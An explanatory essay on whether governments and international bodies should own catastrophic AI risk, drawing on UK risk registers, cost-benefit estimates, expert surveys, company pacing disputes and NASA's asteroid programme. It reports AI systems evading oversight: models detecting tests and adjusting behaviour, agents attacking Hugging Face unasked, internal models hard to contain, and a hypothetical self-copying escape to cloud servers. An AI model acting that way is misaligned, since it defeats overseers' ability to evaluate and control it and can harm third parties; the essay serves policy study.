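# Whether governments and international bodies should take ownership of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI

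## What does it mean for a government to own a catastrophic risk?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their successors. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have warned that such systems could cause disasters at least as bad as a great pandemic. For most of that time, nonprofits, a few academics and the AI companies did nearly all the work to study and reduce the danger. Governments have since joined in. Whether they and the international bodies they form should also become answerable for the result depends on what "answerable" would involve.

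### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or gravely harms people on a scale that overwhelms a country or the world. Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A disaster that left a few survivors who could never rebuild society would also meet this definition.

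Officials use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. Many governments keep a national risk register, a ranked list of the emergencies they plan for. Britain's is the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), the public version of a classified assessment. It scores the impact of sudden emergencies from 1 to 5, where 5 is "catastrophic", meaning large numbers of casualties and high economic costs (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A pandemic scores 5, but so do a national power cut and a failure of the water supply, neither of which threatens humanity. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with separate levels for national harm, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe.

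The size of the event affects who can sensibly own the risk. One ministry can be responsible for a power cut. The Global Priorities Project argued that each nation will tend to spend too little on reducing global risks, because every country benefits whoever pays. This is the usual reason for involving international bodies.

### The AI dangers at issue

Mengesha and colleagues plan for four classes of severe AI threat: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and concentration of power.

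A natural pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, so evolution tends to limit lethality. Genetic engineering might produce pathogens that both kill quickly and spread widely, and an AI system that could coach a non-expert through the work would let more people attempt it.

AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen, but at a scale well short of a catastrophe, such as an attack that cuts off power or water for weeks. After an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools, though investigations were still under way. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also told a committee of MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according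 to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Some of that rise may come from victims getting better at spotting when attackers have used AI.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one way this could happen in a lecture that Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A capable system might recruit human allies, or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

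Many experts now take this possibility seriously, though they disagree about how likely it is. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of the UK government body that tests advanced AI, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

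Concentration of power covers cases where a person, a company or a faction uses AI to seize or keep power that nobody else can contest. Mengesha and colleagues include scenarios where the actor has every legal right to use the technology, so a lawful government could be the source of the risk it is supposed to own.

### What a risk owner does

A risk owner is the named body or official who must assess a risk, act on it and answer for the result. The idea comes from ordinary management. Under the UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the standing guidance for British public bodies, managers own the risks their activities create or control. They run the safeguards from day to day and fix what fails, while other staff oversee them and auditors check both. This structure is often called the three lines of defence.

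Britain makes a "lead government department" responsible for handling a national emergency. The Cabinet Office writes in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the purpose is "to provide a clear line of accountability". The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries, chooses the department, usually the one that already makes policy in the area. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, lists the departments chosen.

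In England, for example, the health ministry owns the risk of infectious disease, including pandemics. It has to watch for new threats, work out how bad a plausible worst case would be, try to prevent it, write and rehearse plans, and lead the response and recovery. The current planning case is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population. The register gives this a 5–25% chance within five years. The ministry's top civil servant answers to the health secretary, who answers to Parliament, so it is clear who is accountable if the plans turn out to be bad.

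The department that owns a risk shares the work with hospitals, councils and other ministries, and must make sure each of them knows its role. The lead department can also change. Under the 2023 arrangements, the environment ministry led the response to a flood and the local government ministry led the recovery.

For AI, the two usages point to different owners. If the owner is the party whose activity creates the risk, AI developers already own it, but if the owner is the party that answers to the public for the country's safety, it has to be part of the state. The UK Government's risk guidance supports both readings. It gives government an inherent role in protecting the public, but it also tells officials to place responsibility with "those best able to control" a risk, who for AI models are currently mostly the developers.

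### Who owns AI risk in Britain

Britain publishes more than most countries about who owns what, and by its own standard catastrophic AI risk has no clear owner. The 2023 list covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces, and an AI emergency is not among them. (The government withheld a small number of risks on security grounds, so the public list is incomplete.)

The 2026 register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure like climate change, following the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. Only "acute" risks, meaning sudden events, receive an impact score, so AI cannot be "catastrophic" in the official sense, however bad the scenario. Departments instead have to show how AI worsens the emergencies they already own, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry,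 the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had renewed the governance of "each catastrophic risk", a category that excludes AI.

Loss of control does appear on a less prominent list, the science ministry's own AI risk register, according to Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When an MP asked what mechanisms coordinate preparation for such scenarios across government, the science minister Kanishka Narayan described research and grants but named no coordinating body, in a separate answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues similarly found that nobody had the job of working out what government as a whole would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

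On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, which puts a named person in charge. But the committee has to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and it doesn't have a lead department's duty to write and rehearse plans.

### A ladder of ownership

"Owning" AI risk involves several jobs, which different bodies can hold. These jobs can be ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and a government can be far along on one without having taken on another.

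| Rung | What it involves | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Stating officially that the danger exists | Governments, researchers, nonprofits |
| Assessing it | Judging how likely and how severe it is | Companies, academics, some ministries |
| Funding research | Paying for ways to make AI safer | Companies, donors, governments |
| Testing systems | Checking particular models for dangerous abilities | Companies, private evaluators, government AI testing institutes |
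| Setting rules | Deciding what developers must do | Companies for themselves; the EU and some US states by law |
| Enforcing them | Investigating and punishing breaches | EU and US state authorities, for their own laws |
| Stopping a system | Shutting down a model or cutting off its computers | Mainly the companies that run the models and data centres |
| Responding to a disaster | Limiting the harm and restoring services | Governments, through general emergency machinery |

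The British government contributes money to research, but it is hard to tell how much. According to Narayan, the Alignment Project, a consortium that funds work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, will distribute up to £27 million. The latest Budget added £500 million for measures ranging from testing advanced AI to protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not announce how much would go to testing.

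Testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work alongside the companies' own testers. In November 2026 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the British institute's help with independent evaluation, which sounds more like a service than an inspection. Testing also has a technical weakness. In the lectures Gibbs covered, Christiano warned that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to the evaluator's apparent preferences.

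Many of the existing rules are the companies' own. Several developers have adopted "if-then commitments" to add stated protections if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability. Legislatures have begun to add legal duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents. The British government's position in March 2026 was that it would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a duty to report presumes a recipient who can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage.

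Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice, some agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need legal power over the cloud provider. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against scenarios of this kind. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. This result is illustrative at best, because the team had identified 65 capabilities, rated only these 13, and gave each at most two ratings. Even so, a government that can receive a warning but cannot act on it has made little progress toward owning the risk.

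The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025) sets out Britain's general framework for responding to disasters. When no department clearly leads, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and advises the prime minister on who should take over. An AI emergency would probably begin that way, with officials deciding who was in charge as it unfolded. Mengesha and colleagues would prefer governments to choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance.

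A government owns the risk in full when it is answerable for every rung, including those where others do the work. Embedding goes one step further by making the job a standing duty of a public institution, with staff, a budget and a legal basis, so that it no longer depends on campaigners or on one prime minister's interest.

### Owning the risk and owning the technology

A government can own the risk from AI without owning an AI company or a model. The Treasury is the lead department for disruption to financial services, and it does not need to own the banks. The defence ministry, by contrast, both runs military nuclear sites and owns the risk of a release from them, so it is responsible for a danger it creates.

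Nationalising AI developers, or building the most advanced systems in a state-run project, would put AI in the same position as those military sites. Either policy might give a government more control over the technology, but it would also make the government a developer, with a developer's reasons to press ahead. A person can consistently want the state to own the risk while opposing both policies.

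### How the work began outside government

The field's first institutions were small and private, or attached to universities, and their researchers worked on AI disasters when almost no ministry did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, was founded in 2000 under a different name. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute ran from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in 2012.

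Governments first got involved as funders. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, which drew more than 100 proposals from workshops in Oxford and Helsinki and recommended three. The report described AI among other risks, but its recommendations concerned geoengineering research, engineered pandemics and international attention to existential risk in general.

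People have since moved between the sectors. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nonprofits also still warn the public about risks. In November 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

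### The main answers

Four positions recur in the argument over who should own the risk.

- The state should own it, because only elected governments can answer to everyone whom a disaster would harm. Burnham takes this view of AI's future, and Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, argues that the public cannot rely on a handful of companies.
- The state should set duties and let others do the work, with companies managing the danger and independent experts checking them.
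- Industry should lead, because developers understand their systems best and can change them fastest.
- States are the wrong owners, because they may handle the job badly or turn the technology to their own ends.

People combine these approaches. Burnham, for example, wants elected governments to shape AI's future, and he also proposed to MPs that independent experts check developers' work, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories.

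## Why not leave the work to nonprofits and AI companies?

People who want governments to take responsibility for reducing catastrophic AI risk make four arguments: that private bodies will spend too little on safety, that only states have some of the necessary powers, that nobody else has the right to decide how much risk everyone should accept, and that a legal duty lasts longer than a donor's interest. Any one of these can be wrong without undermining the others, and they justify different amounts of state involvement.

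### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if its supplier cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe fits this definition well. Private donors are therefore tempted to let others pay, like the nations in the Global Priorities Project's argument, and total spending ends up lower than what the beneficiaries would together be willing to pay.

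Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe the same problem for individuals. A person who works for a safer world bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have weak incentives too, since voters seldom reward preparation. But unlike a charity, a government can tax. Shulman and Thornley also argue against leaving citizens' moral commitments, such as protecting future generations, to charities, because many people will contribute only if they know that enough others are contributing as well.

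Companies, by contrast, gain from some kinds of safety. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and an accident brings lawsuits and bad publicity. These incentives weaken as the possible harm grows. A developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt whether it caused $500 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so its owners have little extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Private safety spending is therefore likely to be less dependable for catastrophes than for frequent, modest failures.

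When a developer endangers other people, a government can make the developer bear the cost through liability, compulsory insurance or safety rules, and doesn't have to pay for the safety work. The case for public money is strongest for research whose results anyone can use.

### What prevention is worth

Even if private spending is too low, a government still has to decide how much to add. Shulman and Thornley estimate this with the method US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules:

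**benefit = cut in probability × people at risk × value of a statistical life**

The last term comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

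Shulman and Thornley apply the formula to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion, and they count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. For a cautious calculation, they assume the programme cuts the chance of such an event during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in the event would be at least 5 in 9. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
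2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies give less weight to benefits that arrive later. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 60% larger than the cost. The table below shows the results for different cuts in probability, with the rest of the method unchanged. The cautious inputs are the ones used above, and the central inputs are the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, which Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

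| Cut in the chance of catastrophe over ten years | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit, central inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) | $65 billion | $161 billion |
| 0.05 points (1 in 2,000) | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.1 points (1 in 1,000) | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.5 points (1 in 200) | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |

The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious inputs, or 0.025 on the central ones. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the best estimate, which would make the programme's benefits far greater than its costs, but nobody can measure this number. They support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment in which the reader imagines a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and judges whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every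 thousand. The chapter offers little to settle the matter for a reader who doubts that figure.

The total risk matters too, because a programme cannot remove more risk than exists. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly a twentieth of it. If the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the programme would have to remove all of it.

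The result for AI alone is less sensitive to the inputs. Most of the $400 billion would go to pandemic defences, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. With the cautious inputs, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could still accept that. This calculation is much less useful for judging whether to slow AI down, which could cost far more by delaying medicines and economic growth.

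### Why the case does not need future generations

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot base its policy on that argument, because many voters reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in extinction risk.

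Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is limited by what citizens are willing to pay. It is also familiar to US agencies, which have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive. Counting only those people reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

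They conclude that the United States should spend much more, because it has funded so few of the worthwhile measures. It spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. They put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, but that figure draws on a 2020 estimate and is probably out of date. Cooperation would justify further spending. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cautious test for the United States alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

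Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two public health researchers, had used health economics to make a similar argument for New Zealand in a 2018 *Policy Quarterly* article. They gave more attention to future people and wanted the public to help decide how much those lives should count.

Shulman and Thornley also measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, the unit health economists usually use, where one unit is a year in full health. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit halves and the full programme costs more than it is worth, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still be worth funding. The case for spending more than governments do now is therefore stronger than the case for any particular budget.

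### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how likely various AI harms were and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

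The experts rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

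With no new efforts, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Pragmatic efforts lowered every figure, but five risks stayed above 10%:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

The panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fell by 8 points, to 9%. Its estimate for competition between developers and between states fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. The panel seems to have thought that sensible policy could do a lot to reduce the risk from competition.

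These numbers are better evidence of how worried specialists are than of the true odds. Some participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to do so. Specialists also tend to give higher odds of extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments used much stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths. The $100 billion threshold, by contrast, is low enough for a single severe hurricane to exceed. Saeri and colleagues also did not specify the "pragmatic" efforts, so experts may have imagined different policies.

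The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, scored about the same. Users and the wider public scored 2 or 3 for most risks, even though the experts considered them the most exposed to harm.

This supports a shared arrangement more than a state takeover. The group that includes governments also includes standards bodies, which can be private. Each score also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm, so a government and a developer could both score 5 for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit. They also warn that when many bodies share a responsibility, they can all fail to carry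 it out.

### Why companies struggle to hold back

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said much the same about their own industry. A group of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The head of Anthropic responded with an essay on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

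Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a step it could take alone. Common limits on the pace of progress would need agreement across the industry, and he expected some forms of agreement to need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

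Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking to represent subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The suit also relies on a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

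The claim may well fail, since public replies to an essay fall short of a contract. The plaintiffs object only to rivals restraining themselves together. They accept that companies may ask the government for rules or for an exemption, and that any company may slow down by itself. But the July statement described slowing down alone as very hard, because a company that does it may lose customers and staff to those that don't.

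Antitrust law may leave companies more room to cooperate on safety than the request for a waiver implied. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have several legal ways to do so. Altman also said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting. So the law is probably a weaker barrier to sharing safety research than to an agreement to limit the speed of AI development, which looks more like the restraint on competition that the law is meant to stop.

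Officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, questioned whether they were sincere in seeking regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could protect today's leading companies whether or not it made anyone safer. The companies cannot easily dispel that suspicion, which is one reason to want a public body to set any limit.

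On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

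Two months later, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff who understood the dangers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

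OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and their fear about executives is a prediction. So far the companies have shown some restraint by keeping these models from the public.

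Yet much of the danger remains when a company doesn't release a model. According to Mills, unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding the most powerful systems also prevents customers and independent researchers from examining them.

Amodei defends company action by arguing that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. This is his own account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that help with hiring or sales, and less plausible for a delay that rivals can exploit. Although he is a leading advocate of voluntary action, Amodei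 also wants the law to back it up, and in the same essay he calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development.

### Powers that only states have

A nonprofit evaluator sees only what a company chooses to show it. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access voluntarily, and without a law or a binding contract it could later withdraw that access. A legislature can require access and punish a company that refuses or lies. Intelligence agencies can find out what a foreign laboratory or a group of hackers is doing, often from sources they could never share with a nonprofit. Only governments can make treaties, which is why Amodei leaves coordination with China to the United States and other democracies.

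Private bodies have weaker versions of some government powers. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't open its records, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent it computers. But they have little leverage over a developer that owns its data centres and is willing to go uninsured.

A larger weakness is that a state may not use its powers. The US government has more leverage than most, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are all American. But Fortune reported that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Although private bodies cannot do jobs that require legal powers, a particular government may do them badly or not at all.

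### The right to decide

A developer that trains a dangerous model endangers people who never bought its products or agreed to the risk. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Karpf argues that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power, even if he is sincere. Amodei partly agrees, and writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

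This argument would hold even if companies were excellent at safety, because it concerns who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf. It therefore does not guarantee a cautious decision. If voters elect a government that wants AI to advance quickly, that government has a mandate that a worried chief executive lacks. Anyone who makes this argument has to accept that outcome or explain why some risks are too grave for a majority to impose on a minority.

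American voters can authorise their government to take chances with their own lives, but a global catastrophe would also kill people in India and Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. The argument therefore supports some international say over the largest risks as well as national control.

### A duty that outlasts its donors

Nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk often depend on a few funders, so a whole field can run short of money when one of them changes strategy, as happened when a large foundation withdrew from nuclear funding. A legal duty stays in force until a legislature repeals it, so someone still has to do the work even if officials retire or ministers lose interest.

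Government funding is less secure than a legal duty, because a government can keep the duty in law without providing enough staff to carry it out. Shulman and Thornley point out that President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally contained $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics. Congress had cut that funding by the time the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, although Covid had cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Permanence is also a drawback when a legal duty is badly designed, since the duty may survive for decades, whereas a donor can drop a failing project within a year.

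### Paying for the work and running it

The main objection to public ownership is that these arguments show only that a public good needs public funding. Governments routinely pay others to supply public goods. They buy fighter jets from private manufacturers and pay universities for medical research. Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government fund research on AI safety and governance, but they don't ask it to employ the researchers, and their calculation doesn't depend on who does the work. A government could accept all their figures and just give more money to existing nonprofits and laboratories.

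Supporters of a government role reply that funding is only part of the job. A government that funds safety research needs officials who can tell good work from bad, or it will depend on the advice of those it pays. It cannot leave a developer to decide whether that developer has broken the law, and it cannot buy the right to impose a risk on the public. People also need to know which official is responsible for noticing if the work fails.

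This is a convincing case for keeping legal powers, final decisions and accountability inside the state. It is a much weaker case for keeping research and many kinds of testing there, because outsiders may work faster and have better access to talent.

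## What happened when governments took on other catastrophic risks?

Governments already take responsibility for reducing several catastrophic risks, and some have done so for long enough to have a track record. Outside researchers persuaded the US government to take on two of them, asteroids and unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons. Britain ranked pandemics among its gravest risks for years without a campaign by outside researchers, but was still badly prepared for Covid-19.

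### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre or more across, which hits Earth perhaps once every few hundred thousand years, could throw enough dust into the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world. In the 1980s astronomers began pressing for a systematic search, and in 1992 a NASA committee proposed six telescopes at a cost of about $50 million, according to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast). Nobody built them, and the committee's chairman, Morrison, recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that the idea then had very little support outside one committee of the House of Representatives.

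In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. The next month, a House committee asked NASA to catalogue within ten years every asteroid and comet over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014).

The request brought little money at first. Chapman (1998) told Congress in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* that astronomers had found only 245 of an estimated 2,000 large asteroids, and that the search would take nearly a century at that rate. One leading search got about a quarter of its funding from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. That year, NASA set up a dedicated programme to find 90% of the large asteroids by the end of 2008. The programme ran on about $4 million a year for most of the next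 decade, and it refitted old telescopes because it could not afford new ones. It reached 90% at the end of 2010, two years late.

The job also turned out to be smaller than expected. By 2002 astronomers had cut their estimate of the number of large asteroids to between 900 and 1,300. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports 874 found and about 50 not yet found. Ninety percent of that total is about 830 asteroids, less than half as many as Chapman expected NASA would have to find. Even so, NASA dealt with most of a global danger very cheaply.

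Congress then set a much harder goal. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the White House had requested no new money for this and Congress had provided none. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of these asteroids, half the target, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The share depends on a changing estimate of how many exist. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer put it at about 40% in February 2026.

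The money did come eventually:

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids |
|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |
| 2026 | At least $300 million |

The scientific case for planetary defense had hardly changed since 2005. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, attributes much of the growth to other political goals. The White House proposed large increases for 2011 and 2014, when it also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Congress later began funding a deflection test before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because a Maryland laboratory was about to run out of planetary missions. Dreier infers these motives mainly from timing, though NASA's budget requests cited the astronaut plans.

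That test, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), worked. In September 2022 a spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and threatened nobody. *DART's epic asteroid crash* reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds needed to count as a success. But space officials said in 2026 that the world still had no way to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

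The search also remains unfinished. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts, a scientist at the Planetary Society, blamed a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes. NASA plans to address this with a space telescope called NEO Surveyor, which engineers were still building in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). Funding shortfalls had raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. It should need 10 to 12 years after launch to finish the search, so NASA would finish around 2040, about 20 years after the 2020 deadline.

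Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The next White House request proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 46% (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The legal duty has lasted two decades, but supporters still have to defend its funding every year.

NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, after its inspector general criticised the existing programme as loosely organised, with a single executive in charge. In May 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it, with help from a contractor. The inspector general blamed this partly on the office's position inside a science division that values exploration above practical protection.

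Even this small office has made warnings more reliable. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, although data that ruled it out had been available for more than two months. Few people had funding to check such predictions. In January 2025 the estimated chance that another asteroid would hit in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which NASA's rules now require it to notify the rest of the government. NASA also told the United Nations, and by February further observations had lowered the estimate to almost zero.

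### Unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons

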